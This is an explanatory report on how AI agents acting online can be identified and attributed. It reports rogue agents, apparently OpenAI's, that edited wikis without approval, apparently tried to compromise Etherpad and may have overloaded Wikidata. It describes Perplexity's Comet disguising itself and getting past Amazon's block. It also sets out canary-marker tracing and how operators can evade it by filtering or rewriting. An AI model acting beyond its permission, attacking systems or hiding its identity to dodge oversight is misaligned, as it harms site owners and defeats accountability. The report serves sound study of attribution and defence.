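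Network addresses are harder to fake. The researchers traced 98.5% of the suspected DseWiki edits to addresses belonging to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. OpenAI appears to send some of its traffic from Azure. In *Whitelisted OpenAI IPs from chatgpt_connectors.json but seeing calls from other IPs*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer reports calls from what seem to be Azure addresses missing from OpenAI's published list, and someone replies that this is expected. But many other companies rent Azure servers, so the addresses alone don't identify OpenAI. The 98.5% is also a share of edits the researchers already suspected, so it is independent evidence only if they had picked out those edits by something other than their addresses, such as their text.

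The researchers also found related traffic from ChatGPT-User, OpenAI's page-fetching service. A site can use the service's published IP addresses to confirm that a request is genuine, but not to learn who asked for the page. In its advice on other products, OpenAI similarly warns that an address identifies an OpenAI-operated network, "not a specific user or workspace". OpenAI says ChatGPT-User is for actions that users initiate, not for automatic crawling, and any ChatGPT user can ask about any page. But few people can have had a reason to ask ChatGPT about a dormant German wiki, so the traffic is fairly good evidence that OpenAI's service was used to read the pages, though not that it was used to write them.

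The best evidence that the agents were OpenAI's is probably a series of visits by the company's staff. DseWiki publicly logs its visitors' network addresses, which most sites keep private. Addresses associated with OpenAI first appeared in the log on 21 June, the day before the edits stopped, and 33 appeared on 26 June. The researchers concluded that OpenAI had discovered the message board and had probably intervened. The task might instead have ended on schedule, and the staff might have come to look at someone else's agents. But a hoaxer using OpenAI's name would have needed a lot of luck to produce this sequence.

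The posts suggested that an AI developer was training or testing the agents, but didn't prove which developer. The agents described sets of questions, usually five, with strict time limits. In one example, an agent had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, a break of 43 and a half minutes, and then about a minute for each later question. A hoaxer would have had to invent details like these across thousands of posts, months before anyone was looking for them. The example that the researchers published is an ordinary web search task, although Ars Technica described the exercise as a likely test of hacking ability. The researchers could see only what the agents wrote on the wiki. OpenAI has the records of the agents' reasoning, which would reveal much more about their motives.

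OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters reported it. In a statement on X, it called the "wiki incident" a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions, and compared it to cases it had already disclosed. It argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing such incidents, but did not say when it had learned of this one. A spokesperson told Reuters that the activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face breach and so would not have belonged in a report on that breach. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressured them to keep quiet. Nolan reports that OpenAI denied its lawyers had done so. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report about the wiki, but did not say when.

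The confirmation settled who operated the agents, whereas the network records could only identify a likely operator. But it came more than two months after the edits, and only after outsiders had found the wiki. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that AI companies should no longer be free to decide whether to disclose such events.

The researchers released their data, and Willison converted it into a database that anyone can query, which made further searches easier. Volunteers soon found more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Fortune (2026) put the number at 12 on 9 September and described the agents there as "seemingly built by OpenAI". Such searches can find only agents that left recognisable text in public. An agent that read pages without posting would appear only in the sites' private logs.

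### What the Wikimedia Foundation found

After the reports of rogue agents, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, searched its systems. The investigation focused on OpenAI's agents, so it can't show whether other companies' agents behaved better. Selena Deckelmann, the foundation's chief product and technology officer, published the results on 5 October. Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026) quotes her statement at length.

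The foundation described three kinds of activity by agents that it believes OpenAI operated. First, agents edited its wikis without seeking the approval that Wikipedia requires for bots. Almost all the edits were tests in "sandbox" areas, which general readers don't see. A few changed the settings of a citation tool. The foundation believes these were "potentially malicious" and that the agents meant to use the tool to fetch data from other sites. Second, agents tried and failed to compromise Etherpad, a note-taking tool that the foundation hosts for its volunteers and others. Third, other agents, "also likely operated by OpenAI", kept notes about their tasks in Etherpad but apparently did not use them to coordinate.

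Third, agents made millions of requests to Wikimedia's public APIs, crawled millions of pages, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service. The foundation says this traffic "may have contributed" to a partial outage of the service in May. It found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

Some news reports were less careful. Muncaster (2026), in *Wikimedia Says Rogue AI Agents Abused its Platforms*, writes that the foundation's team "discovered" that OpenAI agents had done these things, whereas the foundation wrote that it "believes" they had. Greig (2026), in *Wikimedia Foundation*, writes that the edits "were not published", but the foundation's point was that they were not on pages general readers see. The foundation published a list of the edits, so outsiders can examine them. The traffic is harder for outsiders to check because the evidence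 is in server logs.

During the outage, half of outside queries to the query service timed out, and six servers supplied data that was more than 20 hours old, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), which cites Wikimedia's incident page. OpenAI did not respond to Greig's publication, The Record, but it told the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti that it had so far found no confirmation that its agents were connected to the outage (РИА Новости, *OpenAI не нашла доказательств связи своих ИИ-агентов са сбоем в Wikimedia*, 2026). It also saw no evidence so far that anyone had compromised Wikimedia's systems or data, according to Миронов's *OpenAI прокомментировала инцидент с "Википедией"* (2026).

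These replies don't contradict the foundation, which said only that OpenAI's agents may have contributed to the outage and had found no compromise. Determining whether they contributed would require measuring how much of the query service's load came from them just before it failed, and that would require a way to distinguish their requests from everyone else's.

Deckelmann complained of "the difficulty and effort involved in investigating and attributing this activity". She asked AI companies, at a minimum, to run their systems so that nonprofit website owners can "easily identify, and choose how they interact with our services". If the agents had been easy to identify, the foundation would have avoided much of the investigation and could have limited their queries in May without slowing down researchers using the same service.

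Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI is reviewing 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of records for unintended agent activity, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day.

### Tracing an agent with marked text

Chocron and colleagues propose a protocol that narrows the vendor's search using a "canary", distinctive text planted for an agent to read. They want a trusted body, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, to make the requests on victims' behalf.

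The protocol has four steps:

1. The trusted body puts the marker in something the agent will read. If the agent answers messages, this can be a reply to it. Otherwise, the body has to predict where the agent will go and plant the marker there in advance.
2. It notes when the agent read the marker, then sends the marker and a narrow time window to every participating vendor.
3. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window. The search stays inside the company, so the trusted body doesn't see other customers' conversations.
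4. The vendor ranks the matching sessions and identifies the accounts behind them. It can warn or suspend an account itself, or pass the results to investigators.

A DseWiki administrator could have added an invented reference number to a page that the agents kept revisiting. If the number appeared in an OpenAI session's logs seconds after an agent opened the page, OpenAI could have identified the session. This method would be more specific than a behavioural fingerprint, which at best suggests which product an agent is.

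An investigator who arrives late may not need to plant a marker, because any long passage the agent read can serve as one if it is unique within the time window. The posts the agents read on DseWiki might therefore have served as markers even in September, if OpenAI still had the logs and someone knew roughly when an agent had read a particular post.

### How well the markers worked

Chocron and his co-authors tested the idea in three settings. For conversations, they generated 200,000 synthetic chats of twelve turns each and used about 180,000 of them as unmarked examples. For web browsing, they marked 10,000 real web pages and compared them with about 200,000 unmarked ones. For hacking, they built an agent on the open model Qwen 3.5-9B and gave it fifteen practice challenges that each required breaking into a small website to find a hidden code.

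Exact strings worked almost perfectly when the operator was not trying to evade them. The vendor's search recovered every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a practice website's responses. The main difficulty was getting the string to the model, because many agents strip or summarise a page before the model reads it. When another language model extracted the content of web pages, each of the eight best-placed kinds of visible marker still got through more than 60% of the time.

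An operator who wants to hide can put a filter between the outside world and the model. In the hacking tests, filtering made the agent less successful, even though the filters had instructions to keep everything it needed. A filter that removed tracking data without knowing about the markers cut the agent's success rate from 46% to 27%, and one designed to find the markers cut it to 9%. But rewording can destroy an exact string without changing the meaning of the text, so the researchers recommend exact strings only for operators who aren't trying to hide.

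For other operators, they use markers based on meaning or style. A caller might sound angry and keep returning to one subject, or a web page might combine a certain purpose, layout and tone. Each property is common, so the trusted body secretly picks several from a long list and plants them together. The vendor looks for them with a classifier and reports a match if it finds enough in one session.

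The table shows results with five planted properties. A match required four of the five for web pages and hacking, and three for conversations. In general rephrasing, the operator rewords everything without knowing the list of properties. In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the list and tries to replace every property on it.

| Setting | Marked sessions found, no filter | After general rephrasing | After targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
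|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking challenges | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

General rephrasing did little damage to the markers except in conversations, where targeted rewriting defeated most of them. The researchers suggest that markers survived better in web pages because the pages repeat their purpose in headings, menus and body text, so a rewriter misses some instances. The figures for web pages and hacking may be somewhat inflated, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text to use.

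The secrecy of the selection is what makes evasion hard. Suppose the list has *n* properties, the trusted body plants *k* of them, and a match requires *m*. An operator who always removes the same *s* properties escapes if at least *k* − *m* + 1 of the planted ones are among them. If the classifier finds every property that remains, the probability of escape is

P(escape) = Σ C(*s*, *i*) × C(*n* − *s*, *k* − *i*) ÷ C(*n*, *k*),

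where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*, and the sum covers every *i* from *k* − *m* + 1 to *k*. The conversation tests had a list of 30 properties. With five planted and three needed for a match, an operator who removes 10 of the 30 escapes about 19% of the time, and one who removes 20 escapes about 81% of the time. To be certain of escaping, the operator must remove 28.

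Removing that much also damages what the agent reads. In conversations with nine planted properties, targeted rewriting reduced the share of marked sessions found from 100% to 84.7%, but it also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers in them. In hacking tests with six planted properties, it cut the agent's success rate from 39% to 17%. The markers themselves seem to have lowered the success rate somewhat, since it was 46% on unmarked websites.

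An operator who knows the list and the matching threshold can block every match by dropping any session that contains enough of the listed properties, but ordinary sessions contain them too. With nine planted properties and a threshold of six, the operator would have to discard 84% of unmarked conversations. For web pages, with seven planted properties and a threshold of six, the figure was 45.9%. Ignoring 84% of victims would lose a scammer a lot of money, though an operator with cheap agents and an endless supply of targets might accept the loss.

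### False matches and agents out of reach

A small error rate can implicate many innocent customers, because the vendor compares the marker with every session in the time window. If 10,000 web sessions were active, about 1,060 innocent ones would match at the 10.6% rate in the table. Requiring all five properties would reduce that to about 200, but the vendor would then find only 86.3% of marked sessions. With seven properties planted and six required, about 23 innocent sessions would match, and the vendor would find 76.7% of marked ones. The matches are leads to investigate, not grounds for suspending every customer who matches. Chocron and his co-authors want vendors to review matches before acting and to set thresholds according to the harm a mistake would cause.

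A random string is very unlikely to match by chance, but it can still point to the wrong agent. If a researcher's agent reads the marked wiki page within the same few minutes as the offending agent, both sessions will contain the string. Someone who recognised the marker could also feed it to another person's agent to frame that person. Even a correct match may lead to a stolen account or to an agent that an attacker had redirected through prompt injection.

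The marker also has to reach the model. An agent can write a script that downloads a million pages and then read only a summary of the results, so markers might not have traced much of the bulk traffic that Wikimedia recorded.

The protocol can't trace agents that run entirely on the operator's own computers, because no vendor has a log to search. It covers open models only when an outside company hosts them. Chocron and his co-authors expect most capable agents to keep using hosted models, which are stronger and easier to set up, and cite criminals and a suspected state-sponsored group that used them. An operator determined not to be traced can still run a weaker model locally.

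The protocol also relies on the vendor to search honestly and report what it finds, which is reasonable when the suspect is one customer among millions. On DseWiki, OpenAI was both the vendor and the operator, so a request to trace the agents would have gone to the company that had known about them for weeks without telling the public.

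## Legal duties to identify bots and agents

A platform can ask agents to identify themselves, but a vendor that expects to be blocked has a good reason to refuse. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over its refusal to identify an agent that shops in customers' Amazon accounts. Cloudflare had earlier accused Perplexity of disguising its crawlers.

### Amazon's complaint about Comet

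The agent, called the Assistant, is an optional feature of Perplexity's browser, Comet, which runs on the customer's computer. When a customer asks it to buy something, the Assistant takes screenshots of the Amazon page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that Amazon communicates only with the customer's computer. The browser's user-agent string also identified Comet as Google Chrome, so it didn't distinguish the Assistant from a customer shopping by hand.

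Amazon's terms require agents to identify themselves. On 31 October 2025, Kaba, a lawyer for Amazon, sent Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, a letter giving Amazon's version of its dispute with Perplexity (*Demand to Cease and Desist*, Kaba 2025). The letter describes an earlier disagreement in November 2024, when Perplexity placed orders for its users through a few Amazon accounts that it managed itself. Perplexity agreed to keep its agents out of the store until the companies had settled terms. In August 2025, Amazon noticed Comet's agent in customers' accounts and asked Perplexity to identify it, but Perplexity refused.

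Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August. Within 24 hours, Perplexity released a version of Comet designed to get past it, according to the complaint as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The complaint also alleges that when Amazon contacted Srinivas in September, he didn't deny that Comet was using the store without identifying itself. Kaba's letter gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply, and Amazon sued the next day.

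The suit relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar California statute. The CFAA prohibits accessing a computer without authorisation but doesn't require software to identify itself, so Amazon had to challenge the disguise through a hacking claim. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* quotes the relevant counts. One accuses Perplexity of obtaining customers' private information without Amazon's authorisation. Another alleges fraud, because Comet's concealed commands passed for requests from logged-in customers. Amazon argued that it needed to recognise agents to protect customers, since attackers can hijack an agent like Comet through prompt injection.

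Perplexity replied that an agent working for a user is different from a crawler or scraper and should be able to do what the user may do. In a blog post quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, the company accused Amazon of rejecting "your right to hire labor, to have an assistant". According to Semafor's *Perplexity cries ‘bully’ over Amazon’s legal threats* (2025), it also argued in the post that Amazon cares more about advertising and upselling than about its customers.

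The comparison with a human assistant supports letting the agent in but not disguising it, since an assistant can shop for an employer without pretending to be the employer. Educated Guesswork, which favours users' control over their own software, defends the disguise better by noting that other browsers, such as Vivaldi, also use Chrome's string so that sites treat them properly. The essay adds that if a site's terms could dictate a customer's software, a site could also ban ad blockers and sue the companies that make them. Compatibility may explain why Comet originally used Chrome's string, but if Amazon's account is accurate, it doesn't explain the new version that followed Amazon's barrier.

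### What the courts decided

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Perplexity's Comet agent out of Amazon while the case continued. She found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. On this view, a customer's consent isn't enough if the site objects. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, paused the order before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

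On 4 August the Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction because it thought Amazon was unlikely to prove that Perplexity had "accessed" its computers. The CFAA applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court as calling the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Since Perplexity's servers never communicated directly with Amazon's, the court concluded that the customer had accessed Amazon with the tool's help. It also worried that Amazon's reading of the law could make ordinary people criminals for using an AI browser.

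Amazon's lawyer had argued that the customer can't be the only one accessing the store, because the shopping stops if the connection to Perplexity is cut. Educated Guesswork answers that Perplexity could include a less powerful model in the browser. The agent would then work without the connection, and Amazon would probably object just as much. But the essay also describes a weakness in using the route of the traffic to decide who is responsible. A vendor could send the browser instructions that the user never asked for, and every request would still come from the user's computer. The court declined to decide whether a developer with more control over its agent would be the one accessing the site, according to ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026).

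The ruling didn't settle whether an agent has to identify itself. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that Perplexity had declined to use a user-agent string that would have let Amazon recognise and block the Assistant. That refusal might have affected whether the access was authorised, but the court didn't reach that question. EFF, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case, welcomed the decision because large companies often use the CFAA to threaten people who build useful tools, but acknowledged that Amazon might have other claims.

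Because the ruling emphasizes whose computer contacts the site, a vendor is more likely to be liable under the CFAA if its agent runs on the vendor's servers than if it runs on a customer's computer. The ruling therefore gives vendors no reason to use their own servers, even though agents that run there are easier to label reliably.

Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* reported that Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the August ruling. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September. The case continues in the lower court, where Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals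 court something contradicted by evidence from Perplexity's own servers.

Contract law suits Amazon's complaint better than hacking law does, because Amazon's terms do include a duty to identify agents. The Ninth Circuit said in a footnote that its ruling doesn't stop Amazon from regulating access through its terms. Contract claims can succeed where hacking claims fail. Ropes & Gray notes that the data company hiQ won an important CFAA ruling against LinkedIn, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping the site and using fake profiles. The case ended with a $500,000 judgment and a permanent injunction against hiQ.

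Amazon's terms bind only those who agreed to them, most clearly its customers. In a comment on McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users, whom Amazon might now pursue instead. He sees a problem either way, because people shouldn't have to study every site's terms before using their own software, but Amazon had made its wishes very clear.

### Telling a person or telling a platform

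Amazon wants agents to identify themselves to the platform, whereas the best-known disclosure laws require telling people that they are dealing with a machine.

California's bot disclosure law, SB 1001, has been in force since July 2019. It prohibits using a bot to interact with someone in California online with the intent to mislead them about its artificial identity, but only if the purpose is to deceive them about the content of the communication in order to encourage a sale or influence a vote. An operator who clearly discloses the bot isn't liable.

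These conditions exclude most of the conduct that has troubled platforms. The University of Zurich researchers who hid their use of AI from Reddit users weren't selling anything or campaigning in an election, and neither was the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer. The law also defines a bot as an account on which a person is responsible for almost none of the activity. If Ana sometimes writes her own comments and sometimes leaves them to an agent, her account probably isn't a bot.

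SB 1001 places no duty on platforms and sets no penalty of its own. Public prosecutors would have to use California's unfair competition law, which allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. SB 1001 has led to no well-known enforcement action, probably in part because a prosecutor has to find the operator and then prove what the operator intended.

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act is broader because it applies beyond sales and elections and requires no proof of intent to deceive. Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The duty falls on the provider, usually the company that developed the system, and not on everyone who runs it.

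Other parts of Article 50 concern authorship. Providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output in a machine-readable form. Organisations that publish AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. The disclosure duty doesn't apply to people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so it may not cover hobbyists who run agents on Wikipedia.

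The EU's 2026 amendment to the AI Act postponed the rules for high-risk systems but not the duty to tell people they are dealing with AI, which has applied since 2 August 2026. For generators already on the market by that date, the amendment delayed the marking duty until 2 December 2026.

| | SB 1001 | Article 50, interaction duty | Amazon's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | The person using the bot | The AI system's provider | Agents that use the store |
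| Who receives the information | The person the bot addresses | The person dealing with the system | Amazon |
| Main limit | Intent to deceive for a sale or a vote | No notice needed if the AI is obvious | Depends on who has accepted the terms |
| Consequence | Up to $2,500 per violation under another law | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies | Blocking or a contract claim |

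A law that requires an AI agent to be disclosed to readers doesn't ensure that the website can identify it, and the reverse is also true. Suppose Ana's agent opens her browser and posts the comment about the Mill Road bridge, with a notice that an AI system wrote and posted it. Readers can see the notice, but unless the site's software reads it too, the site can't set a separate rate limit for the agent or count its posts. A signed request would identify the agent to the site but not to readers.

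Neither statute would help Amazon's complaint much. Article 50 protects human beings, but Comet's agent mostly interacts with the store's software. SB 1001 counts companies as persons, but an account that the customer also uses by hand is unlikely to count as a bot under it. It is also hard to argue that an agent paying the listed price with the customer's own card deceives Amazon about the content of a communication.

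### Where vendors' terms put responsibility

The Ninth Circuit treated the user as the one who accesses a site. Vendors' contracts similarly make users responsible for what the tools produce. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents covering nine AI coding tools, including tools from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Two researchers independently read the documents and recorded how each handled ownership, liability, data and delegated use.

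Vendors usually give users whatever rights the vendor has in the output and make users responsible for its accuracy and legality. OpenAI tells users in its terms to check output before relying on it. GitHub requires them to make sure that Copilot's suggestions don't break the law or infringe anyone's rights. Anthropic's terms also cover "Actions", such as manipulating software, and put the use of these Actions "solely at your own risk". They cap Anthropic's liability at the greater of $100 or the amount the customer has paid. Cursor and Replit also require users to cover some of the vendor's losses from claims or damage that their use causes.

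OpenAI protects some business customers against claims over output, but not if they have ignored or switched off the relevant safety features. Its terms also forbid users to present output as human-written. This duty is contractual, and OpenAI is the party that can enforce it.

Treude concludes that the documents treat delegating a task to an agent as another way of using a tool, so the user is responsible however much the agent decided without them. This rule is reasonable when a programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it. It is harder to defend when an agent works alone for hours, though the user chose to leave it running.

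The study covers coding tools, and the documents are contracts between a vendor and its customers. They can't by themselves prevent an injured outsider from suing the vendor. But they indicate whom the vendor will blame, and outsiders often can't identify that person. Scott Shambaugh, the matplotlib maintainer, knew that an agent had attacked him but not who ran it. A label naming the right vendor would have led him to a company whose terms probably made its customer responsible, and he would still have needed the vendor or GitHub to find out which customer ran the agent.

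Amazon, by contrast, had a customer account for every purchase, usually with a delivery address and a means of payment, but couldn't reliably tell which purchases an agent had made. If the law holds the user responsible, Amazon already knows whom to approach. But it has little to gain from suing its own customers, and a case against one of them wouldn't change how Comet works for the rest.

### What a penalty adds to a label

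A legal duty can make concealment itself an offence or a breach of contract. Under a rule like Amazon's, the platform could object to an undisclosed agent without showing that a particular purchase harmed someone. That would help in a case like Amazon's against Perplexity. According to Cooley, the Ninth Circuit found Amazon's evidence of harm weak because it consisted largely of warnings that the Assistant might miss the best price or product. The court also wasn't persuaded by Amazon's cybersecurity concerns.

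The duty is useful only after someone has noticed the agent and found a defendant. Amazon discovered Comet through its own technical work, and Kaba complained that Amazon had to repeat the work each time Perplexity got around its controls. Perplexity was then easy to pursue in court, because it is a company with an office in San Francisco and a product to protect. An anonymous operator who gives GitHub only an email address has much less to fear. A court may be able to order GitHub or a vendor to hand over records, but they may lead to a false name, a stolen account or a country where a judgment is hard to enforce.

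Courts also rule far more slowly than companies can change their software. By Amazon's account, Perplexity got past Amazon's barrier in less than a day in August 2025. More than a year later, Amazon was filing a new complaint and still had no ruling on whether Comet must identify itself.

Meanwhile, Amazon has kept blocking agents. On 20 September 2026, the evening before it filed that complaint, it began blocking Muse, Meta's personal agent, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Constantin reports that Amazon alleged Muse didn't identify itself and apparently stored customers' login details. When Meta launched Muse, it said the agent can't see passwords. Customers who sent Muse to the store saw a warning that an "unauthorized AI agent" was breaking terms they had accepted. Amazon could evidently recognise at least some of Muse's visits without a label, and it didn't need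 a court's permission to block them.

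## Why operators accept or avoid labels

Most operators face a milder version of the choice Perplexity faced at Amazon. They can weigh what they would gain with a label against what they would gain without one and what they would lose if caught.

### A model of the choice

Let V_l be the value to an operator of acting with a label, and V_u the value of acting without one. Let p be the chance that a platform catches the unlabelled agent, and F the operator's loss if it does, such as a closed account or a fine. An operator who is caught also gets none of V_u. A self-interested operator therefore accepts the label when

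V_l ≥ (1 − p)V_u − pF,

which is the same as

p ≥ (V_u − V_l) ÷ (V_u + F).

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the numbers in the table are only illustrative. The last column gives the chance of being caught at which the label becomes worth accepting.

| Situation | V_l | V_u | F | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the account is costly | 4 | 10 | 20 | 20% |
| A new account is cheap | 4 | 10 | 1 | 55% |
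| New account cheap, label worth more | 7 | 10 | 1 | 27% |
| New account cheap, unlabelled agents restricted | 4 | 6 | 1 | 29% |
| New account cheap, platform blocks labelled agents | 0 | 10 | 1 | 91% |

When accounts are cheap, the platform needs a detection rate nearly three times as high. It can compensate by giving labelled agents more or unlabelled ones less. If it blocks every agent that identifies itself, it has to catch almost all the others. Perplexity's situation at Amazon was close to the one in the last row of the table, except that a company with a product to protect loses more than the price of an account if caught.

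An AI agent made the same complaint about blocking. *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces two emails whose senders described themselves as autonomous agents. One wrote that it declared itself an AI in everything it posted, and that websites blocked it just as they block bots that declare nothing. It concluded, "Every incentive in that design points toward concealment." Nobody has checked its account, and it probably overstates how often sites stop declared bots from reading pages, since only 5.7% of popular sites blocked the openly declared research bot that Chen and colleagues invented. However, the agent was mostly trying to open accounts and post, which sites restrict more tightly.

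### Making the label worth having

A service can raise V_l by giving agents better access than people get. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "agent channels" that keep agents' traffic separate from other traffic. A service could allow more requests on such a channel than on its ordinary pages, and could close it in an emergency without shutting out people. The paper warned in January 2025 that the opportunity might not last, because agents still had trouble with pages designed for people but could soon improve. Agents have since improved, so a channel now has to be faster or less restricted than the website to attract operators.

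An agent using such a channel might have to present an ID. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes one for each "instance" of a system, roughly one user's session with it. The ID would include a unique identifier and information such as the system's documentation, past incidents, and links to any agents that the instance created or that created it. If an agent started several others to make scam phone calls, investigators could follow the links back to the first agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that police could often find them by tracing network addresses, so the ID might only save time.

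They also give two reasons someone might present an ID. Services could slow down visitors without one, and governments could require IDs for a few risky activities, such as large financial transactions. They recommend limited trials in which agents without IDs can still get in. They cite HTTPS, the encrypted form of web connection, as a precedent because it became normal without a central enforcer, partly because browsers warned people about sites that lacked it. But a website can't expect an agent ID from every visitor the way a browser can expect a certificate from every website, because most of the website's visitors may be people.

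A service can avoid that problem by limiting risky actions for everyone. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for managers of public services and established businesses, recommends checking an agent's credentials when it has them. For visitors that show none, it recommends spending caps, a fresh request for the person's confirmation, receipts and a way to undo mistakes. In the model, these measures lower V_u without the service having to work out which customers are agents. They also inconvenience people, so they suit a bank transfer better than a comment about a bridge.

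Raising V_l is also risky, because a more valuable label attracts dishonest operators too. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy practices but often didn't check them. Research they cite found that certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A platform that rewards labelled agents with higher limits therefore has to supervise them, or it will mainly help the operators who most want those limits.

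An attacker who can copy an agent's ID can get an innocent user blamed for what the attacker's agent does. Operators can lend their IDs, though a borrower might ruin an ID's reputation. People who run agents on their own computers have no company to issue them IDs, so they would be locked out without a simple service that issues IDs automatically.

### What a label reveals about the user

Some honest people would rather not have their agents labelled. In *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, written after an IETF meeting that discussed identifiers for agents, Flanagan (2026) imagines someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview they are hiding from their employer. Those instructions reveal much more about the person than visits to airline websites do. If several services can recognise the same agent,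 they may be able to combine what each knows about its user.

Flanagan also points out that services have commercial reasons to identify agents. An agent that compares prices and buys the cheapest ticket never sees an advertisement or an offer of an upgrade. Its user gains nothing from helping the airline recognise it, so V_l is low even though the purchase is legitimate.

How much a label reveals depends on its design. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes three linked tokens. If Ana's agent used them on the news site, one would identify Ana, another would describe the agent, and the third would record what Ana had authorised the agent to do and until when. The site could then verify that the visitor is an agent, that it acts for Ana, and that she permitted the action. The paper acknowledges two drawbacks. Ana might have to sign in separately for every service her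 agent uses, and the company that vouches for her identity, such as Google, could track the agent across services.

The system could give Ana a different pseudonym at each service, or let her agent disclose only the facts a site needs. Flanagan notes that a service can often check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. But these protections complicate the system, and agents that pass work to other agents complicate it further. According to *AI Identity*, if Ana's agent passes part of a job to a second agent, which passes it to a third, no standard ready for general use lets every service along the way trace the permission back to Ana.

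### Making a ban last

The model's second row describes most platforms, where a banned operator can open another account. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the underground trade in account registrations was worth between $4.8 million and $128 million a year in 2022. As a remedy, the paper proposes a personhood credential, the kind of anonymous proof of being human that Reddit is considering in World ID.

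The design requires that each issuer give a person at most one credential and that nobody be able to link the person's activity across services, even if the issuer and the services cooperate. Each person has a permanent pseudonym at each service, different from their pseudonyms elsewhere. A service can therefore limit each person to a fixed number of accounts, and a person it bans can't come back under a new name. In the model, F rises from the price of a new account to the loss of the service.

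People could also use the credential to vouch for their agents. A marketplace could then tell that ten agents bidding on a bicycle all belonged to one person, without learning who that person was. If the person let an agent misbehave, the marketplace could refuse any more agents from them for a while.

Adler and colleagues discuss several objections. About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a credential based on such documents would exclude them at first. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents, and the issuers and the largest services would gain power over everyone else. People could also sell or lend their credentials. Without a limit on accounts per credential, the researchers expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and hand them to bots. A limit would make this business much smaller. Having several issuers would protect people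 from a single powerful one, but each person could then hold several credentials, which would make it easier to return after a ban.

### What a missing label tells a reader

Adler and colleagues argue that even a voluntary credential could expose untrustworthy agents. They rely on a result from economics called unravelling. If the most trustworthy operators prove that they are trustworthy, the rest look worse on average, so the best of those also have a reason to provide proof. This repeats until only the untrustworthy operators lack proof, and others can identify them by its absence.

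This works poorly when most accounts without a label belong to people. For example, a site might have 1,000 accounts, of which 900 belong to people, 75 to honest agents and 25 to misused agents. None of the misused agents carries a label.

| Who carries a label or credential | Accounts with neither | Misused share of those |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 2.5% |
| 80% of honest agents | 940 | 2.7% |
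| All honest agents | 925 | 2.7% |
| 80% of honest agents and 90% of people | 130 | 19.2% |

If 80% of the honest agents carry labels, a reader should be hardly more suspicious of an unlabelled account than before. Persuading the remaining honest agents to carry labels makes almost no difference, because the 25 misused agents are still mixed in with 900 unlabelled people.

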